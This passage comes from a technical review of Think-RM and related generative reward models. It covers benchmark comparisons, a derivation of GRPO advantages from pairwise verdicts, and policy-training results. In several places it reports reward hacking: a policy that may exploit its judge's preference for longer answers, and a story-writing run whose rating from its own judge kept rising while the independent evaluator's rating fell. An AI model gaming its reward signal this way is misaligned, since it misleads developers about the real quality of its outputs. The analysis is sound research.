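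Hong and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract contains neither claim. It instead reports gains of more than 10% on Chat Hard, more than 5% on RewardBench's reasoning questions and 12% on RM-Bench's mathematics. These are much better supported, although the binary judge's lead on the reasoning questions is 5.9 points over the short-rationale judges but only 4.5 over the BT model. The figures also don't hold for the multiclass judge, whose leads over its best baseline in the three categories are 9.3, 1.3 and 6.2 points.

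All the preprint's comparisons use a single starting model. Hong and colleagues have also released a smaller judge, *Binary-Think-RM-3B* (2025), which starts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Its model card describes strong performance but gives no scores, so later work is a better source of evidence on whether long reasoning helps other models.

### Later evidence on reasoning

Wu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of reasoning than any in the Think-RM preprint. They trained a single model, Qwen3-8B, to judge in two ways. They first trained it to give its verdict immediately, as a single token, A or B. Then they used GRPO to train it to write out its reasoning whenever the word "tie" follows the prompt. The second stage barely changed the accuracy of the immediate verdicts, so any gap between the two modes can't be explained by the immediate verdicts getting worse.

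The model can also reason only when its confidence is low. It first gives an immediate verdict, then reasons only if two measures of confidence, one of which is the gap between the probabilities of A and B, are both below a threshold. The three modes scored as follows on RM-Bench.

| Mode | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average, weighted by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 82.7 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 93.1 | 80.3 |
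| Always reasons | 83.9 | 89.4 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 88.2 |
| Reasons only when unsure | 83.6 | 89.2 | 74.5 | 94.5 | 87.9 |

Reasoning added about 14 points in mathematics, 11 in code, and just over one in chat and safety. The mathematics result is consistent with Think-RM's. The code result shows that a judge of about the same size can gain a lot from reasoning about code, which suggests that Think-RM's failure there was due to its starting model or its small training set.

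Reasoning also introduced errors. On RM-Bench it corrected 952 wrong immediate verdicts but changed 331 right ones to wrong. On RewardBench it corrected 671 and changed 402 to wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute some of these errors to overthinking. Reasoning is also much slower, taking about 27 seconds per verdict, compared with roughly an eighth of a second for an immediate one. Reasoning only when the model was unsure saved 22% of the tokens on RM-Bench and lowered the score by 0.3 points.

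*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal. Its model answers the same prompt several times, and if at least 80% of the answers agree, it accepts that answer without a long trace. About 58% of the paper's benchmark samples met this threshold. As with voting, agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer, but both results suggest that a judge like Think-RM, which writes a long trace for every pair, uses many of its tokens on verdicts it could have reached without them.

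(The 88.2% isn't a clear record either. Wu and colleagues weight their own averages by prompts but compare them with rivals' equally weighted ones. Their nearest rival of the same size, BR-RM-Qwen-8B, is 0.9 points behind with equal weights and 0.8 ahead when both averages are weighted by prompts. Their totals also imply six comparisons per prompt instead of the usual nine. None of this affects the comparison between modes, which all faced the same questions.)

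### What a conventional model can do with more data

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained ordinary BT models on 26 million pairs, over four thousand times as many as Think-RM's BT baseline had. They gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets. People checked a small part of these using search engines and other tools, and the researchers used language models and earlier reward models to filter and relabel the rest.

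Skywork's results suggest that the BT baseline in Think-RM is a poor guide to how well BT models can perform. A Skywork model that started from Llama-3.2-1B, with about an eighth of Think-RM's parameters, scored 76.3% on RM-Bench. That is higher than Think-RM's score by either method of averaging, and the model needs no reasoning tokens. The versions that started from Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B scored 81.1% and 82.6%. So the claim that long reasoning beats BT models holds for small datasets but doesn't extend to a developer who can collect and clean millions of pairs.

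More data doesn't make reasoning redundant, though. Wu and colleagues' judge also started from Qwen3-8B and trained on only 20,000 examples. When it always reasons, it beats the Skywork model on RM-Bench by three to six points, depending on the averaging method. The Skywork model leads by 93.7% to 91.9% on RewardBench and by one point on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively right answers.

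## Training a policy on pairwise verdicts

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, but Think-RM's judge only compares two answers at a time. An advantage depends only on the differences between rewards, so Hong and colleagues have the judge supply those differences directly.

### From verdicts to advantages

For each prompt, the policy writes G answers and the judge compares every pair once. The results go into a matrix, in which d_ij is how much better answer i is than answer j. If the multiclass judge reads answer i as A and answer j as B, and returns the score s, then

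$$d_{ij} = -s, \qquad d_{ji} = -d_{ij}$$

The minus sign is there because negative scores favor A. When answers i and j are compared, a score of −2 counts as +2 for i and −2 for j.

If each answer had a reward, d_ij would be r_i − r_j, and both parts of the GRPO advantage would follow from the matrix:

$$r_i - \bar{r} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} d_{ij}, \qquad \hat{\sigma}_r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2G(G-1)}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}$$

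The first equation says that an answer's distance from the group's mean reward is its average margin over the group. The second holds because the squared gaps between all the rewards add up to 2G times their squared deviations from the mean. Substituting both into the usual formula gives

$$A_i = \frac{D_i}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{G-1}\,Q} + G\epsilon}$$

Here D_i is the sum of row i, and Q is the sum of the squared margins, counting each pair once. An answer's advantage is therefore its row sum divided by a number that is the same for the whole group. (The preprint's formula appears to have Gε under the square root, which doesn't follow from these steps. This makes no practical difference to the multiclass judge but could matter for the binary one.)

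Suppose the judge finds answer 1 slightly better than answer 2, better than answer 3 and much better than answer 4. It finds answer 2 slightly better than both 3 and 4, and answer 4 slightly better than 3.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Row sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | +1.26 |
| Answer 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.21 |
| Answer 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −0.84 |
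| Answer 4 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −0.63 |

The squares of the six margins add up to 17, so the divisor is √(4/3 × 17), or 4.76. Training makes answer 1 much more likely and answer 2 slightly more likely. It discourages answer 3 the most because answer 3 lost all its comparisons, even though answer 4 lost one by the largest margin.

### When the verdicts don't fit together

These six verdicts are slightly inconsistent. Answer 1 beats answer 3 by two points and answer 4 by three, which implies that 3 is better than 4, but the direct comparison went the other way. The row sums average out such contradictions, while the divisor still counts every verdict in full, so contradictions make the advantages smaller. The advantages here are about 5% smaller than they would be if the four answers had rewards that matched the row sums exactly, which would give answer 1 an advantage of 1.32.

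In the extreme case, answer 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, all by one point. Every row then adds up to zero, so the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. That seems right, since the judge gave no reason to prefer any of the three.

This scale has no ties and a maximum margin of three, so the verdicts on four answers can be fully consistent only if each answer is exactly one point from the next. With eight answers, some inconsistency is unavoidable.

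Position bias is harder to detect because the judge reads each pair in only one order. If the lower-numbered answer always came first, a judge that always chose the first answer it read would produce a fully consistent ranking, and the formula would not discount it. The policy's answers are numbered in no particular order, so this bias would add noise without favoring one kind of answer.

### Why longer traces count for less

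A binary verdict doesn't show how strong the preference is, so Hong and colleagues use the length of the reasoning trace as a substitute. The winner gets 1/|R| and the loser −1/|R|, where |R| is the number of tokens in the trace. They argue that long traces often indicate a close call.

A verdict that took 500 tokens therefore counts four times as much as one that took 2,000. An answer that wins one 500-token comparison and loses two 2,000-token ones has a row sum of 0.002 − 0.001 = 0.001. Because the sum is positive, training makes the answer more likely despite its two losses.

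Trace length is a rough measure of doubt, because two long solutions take more checking than two short ones even when one is clearly better. Treating length as a sign of doubt is also in some tension with the rest of the method, which trains the judge on the longest traces available because that made it more accurate. Both can be true, since a difficult comparison may need more reasoning and still leave more doubt. The preprint includes no policy trained without the length rule, so the rule's effect is unknown.

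The rule also applies only within a prompt. If the comparisons for one prompt each take 2,000 tokens, the divisor shrinks along with the row sums, and the prompt has as much influence as one whose comparisons each take 500. Putting Gε under the square root would reduce the influence of the prompt with longer comparisons. With four answers and an ε of one millionth, advantages would shrink by 42% for that prompt and by 6% for the other. Hong and colleagues don't give the value of ε.

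### The cost of comparing every pair

Comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 judgments, which is 6 for four answers and 28 for eight. Hong and colleagues used groups of eight outputs to train the judge but, to save computation, groups of four to train the policy. One pass over their 3,000 prompts takes 18,000 judgments. They used sixteen A100 GPUs, eight to train the policy and eight to run the judge.

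They also capped each judgment at 2,048 tokens. That is probably enough for ordinary conversation, but the binary judge's traces on RM-Bench averaged nearly that length, so the cap would probably cut off many of them before they reached a verdict. Using the judge to train a policy on mathematics, where its accuracy lead is largest, would require a higher cap and more computation.

Running comparisons in parallel reduces the delay. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on pairwise verdicts. When they increased the images per prompt from 8 to 16, comparisons per step rose from 112 to 480, but judging time rose only from 7 seconds to 22.

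Another approach is to make fewer comparisons. The Reward Reasoning Models team used a knockout tournament, and others have compared each answer with a single reference answer. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes no comparisons at this stage. Its judge reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score, so eight answers need eight judgments.

Training is difficult because human preference data records which of two answers is better but doesn't score either one. Song and colleagues have the judge write several critiques of the preferred answer and several of the rejected one. A critique of the preferred answer earns a reward of +1 if its score beats the rejected answer's average score by a set margin, and −1 if it doesn't. The rule is reversed for critiques of the rejected answer. They then use GRPO to update the judge.

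In the policy experiment, the Reward Reasoning Models judge made 32 comparisons for every eight answers, while IRPM made eight evaluations. Judging took 210 seconds per step with IRPM, compared with 560 with RM-R1. Training the IRPM judge took 22 hours longer, but training the policy took 61 hours less.

Scoring answers one at a time may reduce accuracy somewhat. Among 32-billion-parameter judges trained on the same 21,000 pairs, the pairwise judge scored 84.3% on RM-Bench and IRPM scored 79.6%, but IRPM did better on JudgeBench, with 74.6% to 71.1%. An IRPM judge that started from the same Llama model as Think-RM scored 78.1% on RewardBench, about eight points below binary Think-RM, though it was trained on more than three times as many pairs. But its training had no imitation stage, so the gap isn't due only to the scoring format.

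### How good were the chat models?

Hong and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

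| Judge that trained the policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.54 | 31.11 | 2,296 |
| BT model | 27.49 | 33.14 | 2,300 |
| Human rationales, 4 votes | 31.85 | 40.30 | 2,430 |
| QwQ rationales, 4 votes | 31.72 | 41.06 | 2,408 |
| Think-RM, binary | 31.56 | 47.20 | 2,838 |
| Think-RM, multiclass | 31.94 | 42.68 | 2,574 |

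All four policies trained on pairwise verdicts beat the policy trained with the BT model, by at least four points with length control and at least seven without. In their NeurIPS abstract, Hong and colleagues claim "superior end-policy performance" over traditional approaches, and the claim is correct for the BT model.

Think-RM's lead over the short-rationale judges depends on answer length. The binary Think-RM policy has the best raw win rate by six points, but its answers are 24% longer than the starting model's. With length control, it falls slightly behind both short-rationale policies, while the multiclass policy leads them by about 0.1 points. These length-controlled differences are too small to be meaningful on a benchmark with about 800 prompts.

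The correction treats padding and useful detail alike, so some of the binary policy's raw lead could come from better answers. The policy could also have learned to exploit a preference for longer answers in the judge. Hong and colleagues don't investigate which explanation is right. The policy trained with the BT model, the type of reward model they criticize for reward hacking, hardly changed the length of its answers.

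Think-RM also didn't use the fewest tokens to get these results. The judge with short, human-style rationales voted four times on each of six pairs, giving 24 judgments per prompt. If the judgments were as long as on HelpSteer2, that judge used about 2,400 tokens per prompt, binary Think-RM used about 6,100, and the QwQ-style judge would have used about 9,200.

Hong and colleagues attribute the similar length-controlled results to the judges' similar accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set, which was 65.03% for Think-RM and 64.42% for the short-rationale judges. They think the prompts are too easy for long reasoning to help. But 65% is low for easy comparisons. Perhaps the prompts are easy to answer but the preferences are hard to predict, because people disagree about which of two acceptable replies is better, and long reasoning wouldn't help much to predict that choice.

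A better test would use harder prompts. Song and colleagues come closest, with training questions from WebInstruct and a test on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions. Training with IRPM raised their policy's score from 47.9% to 54.0%, more than training with a 27-billion-parameter BT model from Skywork did. With four votes per answer, IRPM raised the score to 56.6%, which also beat training with RM-R1. This suggests that judges that write out their reasoning can be better for training policies on hard questions, although these judges also differed in starting model and training data.

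### The judge or the pairs?

The policy experiment changes both the reward model and the form of GRPO. Ordinary GRPO used scores from the BT model, while the pairwise version used verdicts from the generative judges. The four-point gain could therefore come from better judging, from training on comparisons, or from both.

A useful control for this question has to use only which response in each pair the BT model scores higher, without the size of the difference. If the matrix contained the score differences themselves, d_ij = r_i − r_j, the formula would reduce to ordinary GRPO and the advantages would not change.

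Wang and colleagues ran that control for image generation. They took an existing reward model's scores for eight images per prompt, compared the scores in pairs, and used each image's win rate as its reward. They also trained a version on win rates from a separate judge that compares images directly. UniGenBench measures how closely the images follow the prompts.

| Training signal | UniGenBench score |
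|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 |
| Scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from the same scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 |

Switching from scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and changing the judge added another 5.1. Wang and colleagues still regard the switch to comparisons as the main reason training became more stable. Under direct scoring, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style while their scores kept rising. Using win rates calculated from the same scores removed much of the drift.

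They blame the drift on how GRPO rescales rewards. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, scores of 3.01 and 3.02 have nearly the same effect as scores of 1 and 2, so tiny and possibly meaningless gaps produce large updates. Win rates may not solve this, since a win by a hundredth of a point still counts as a full win, but they do stop one extreme score from dominating the group.

The equivalent test for Think-RM would turn the BT model's scores into wins and losses and train a policy on those. If that policy performed as well as the ones trained with generative judges, the pairwise method would explain the gains. The image results suggest that the judge matters more, but they come from a different kind of model and different judges.

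### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

A policy can tolerate a fair number of random mistakes in the judge's verdicts. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10% of their judge's verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because they encourage reward hacking, and accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't distinguish them from random ones.

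In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026) reported a case in which more accurate judges usually trained worse policies. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter evaluator to predict which of two short stories from Reddit got more votes, and it was right on 79% of held-out pairs. The evaluator then labeled the pairs used to train smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges reasoned before their verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

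At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the evaluator more often on a fixed set of stories. The researchers then used the judges to train policies. A policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge chose between them, and the online DPO algorithm made the policy more likely to write the chosen story and less likely to write the other. The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs on which its two verdicts cancelled out. The large evaluator rated the policies throughout training.

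The answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. The exception was the setting with the smallest policy, where the reasoning judge produced the slightly higher-rated one. In five of the eight settings, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. The average gap between the policies' best ratings was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

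A policy's rating from its own judge can rise while its rating from the evaluator falls. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size reached its highest evaluator rating, 803, at step 320. By step 460 that rating had fallen to 501, while the rating from its own judge had risen from 1,808 to 1,972. Training the judge for longer didn't necessarily improve the policy. A version of the judge with 79.2% accuracy on the fixed set trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

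A possible explanation is that the policy keeps producing new kinds of stories, and the judge's accuracy on old ones is a poor guide to where it will go wrong on the new ones. Raychev and colleagues also point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they make their errors on different pairs. They didn't measure how often each judge was right about the policy's own stories, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

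These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge a worse trainer. The answer-only judges learned by imitating labels and the reasoning judges by GRPO, so the training method changed along with the format. All the policies wrote fiction, where there is less to work out than in a mathematics problem. Hong and colleagues' policy experiment had no answer-only generative judge, so it doesn't offer a direct comparison.

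The evaluator may also have favored the answer-only policy, since it was an answer-only judge from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare stories from the best-rated policies in two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. Highly rated policies could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy at its peak began with the same line.
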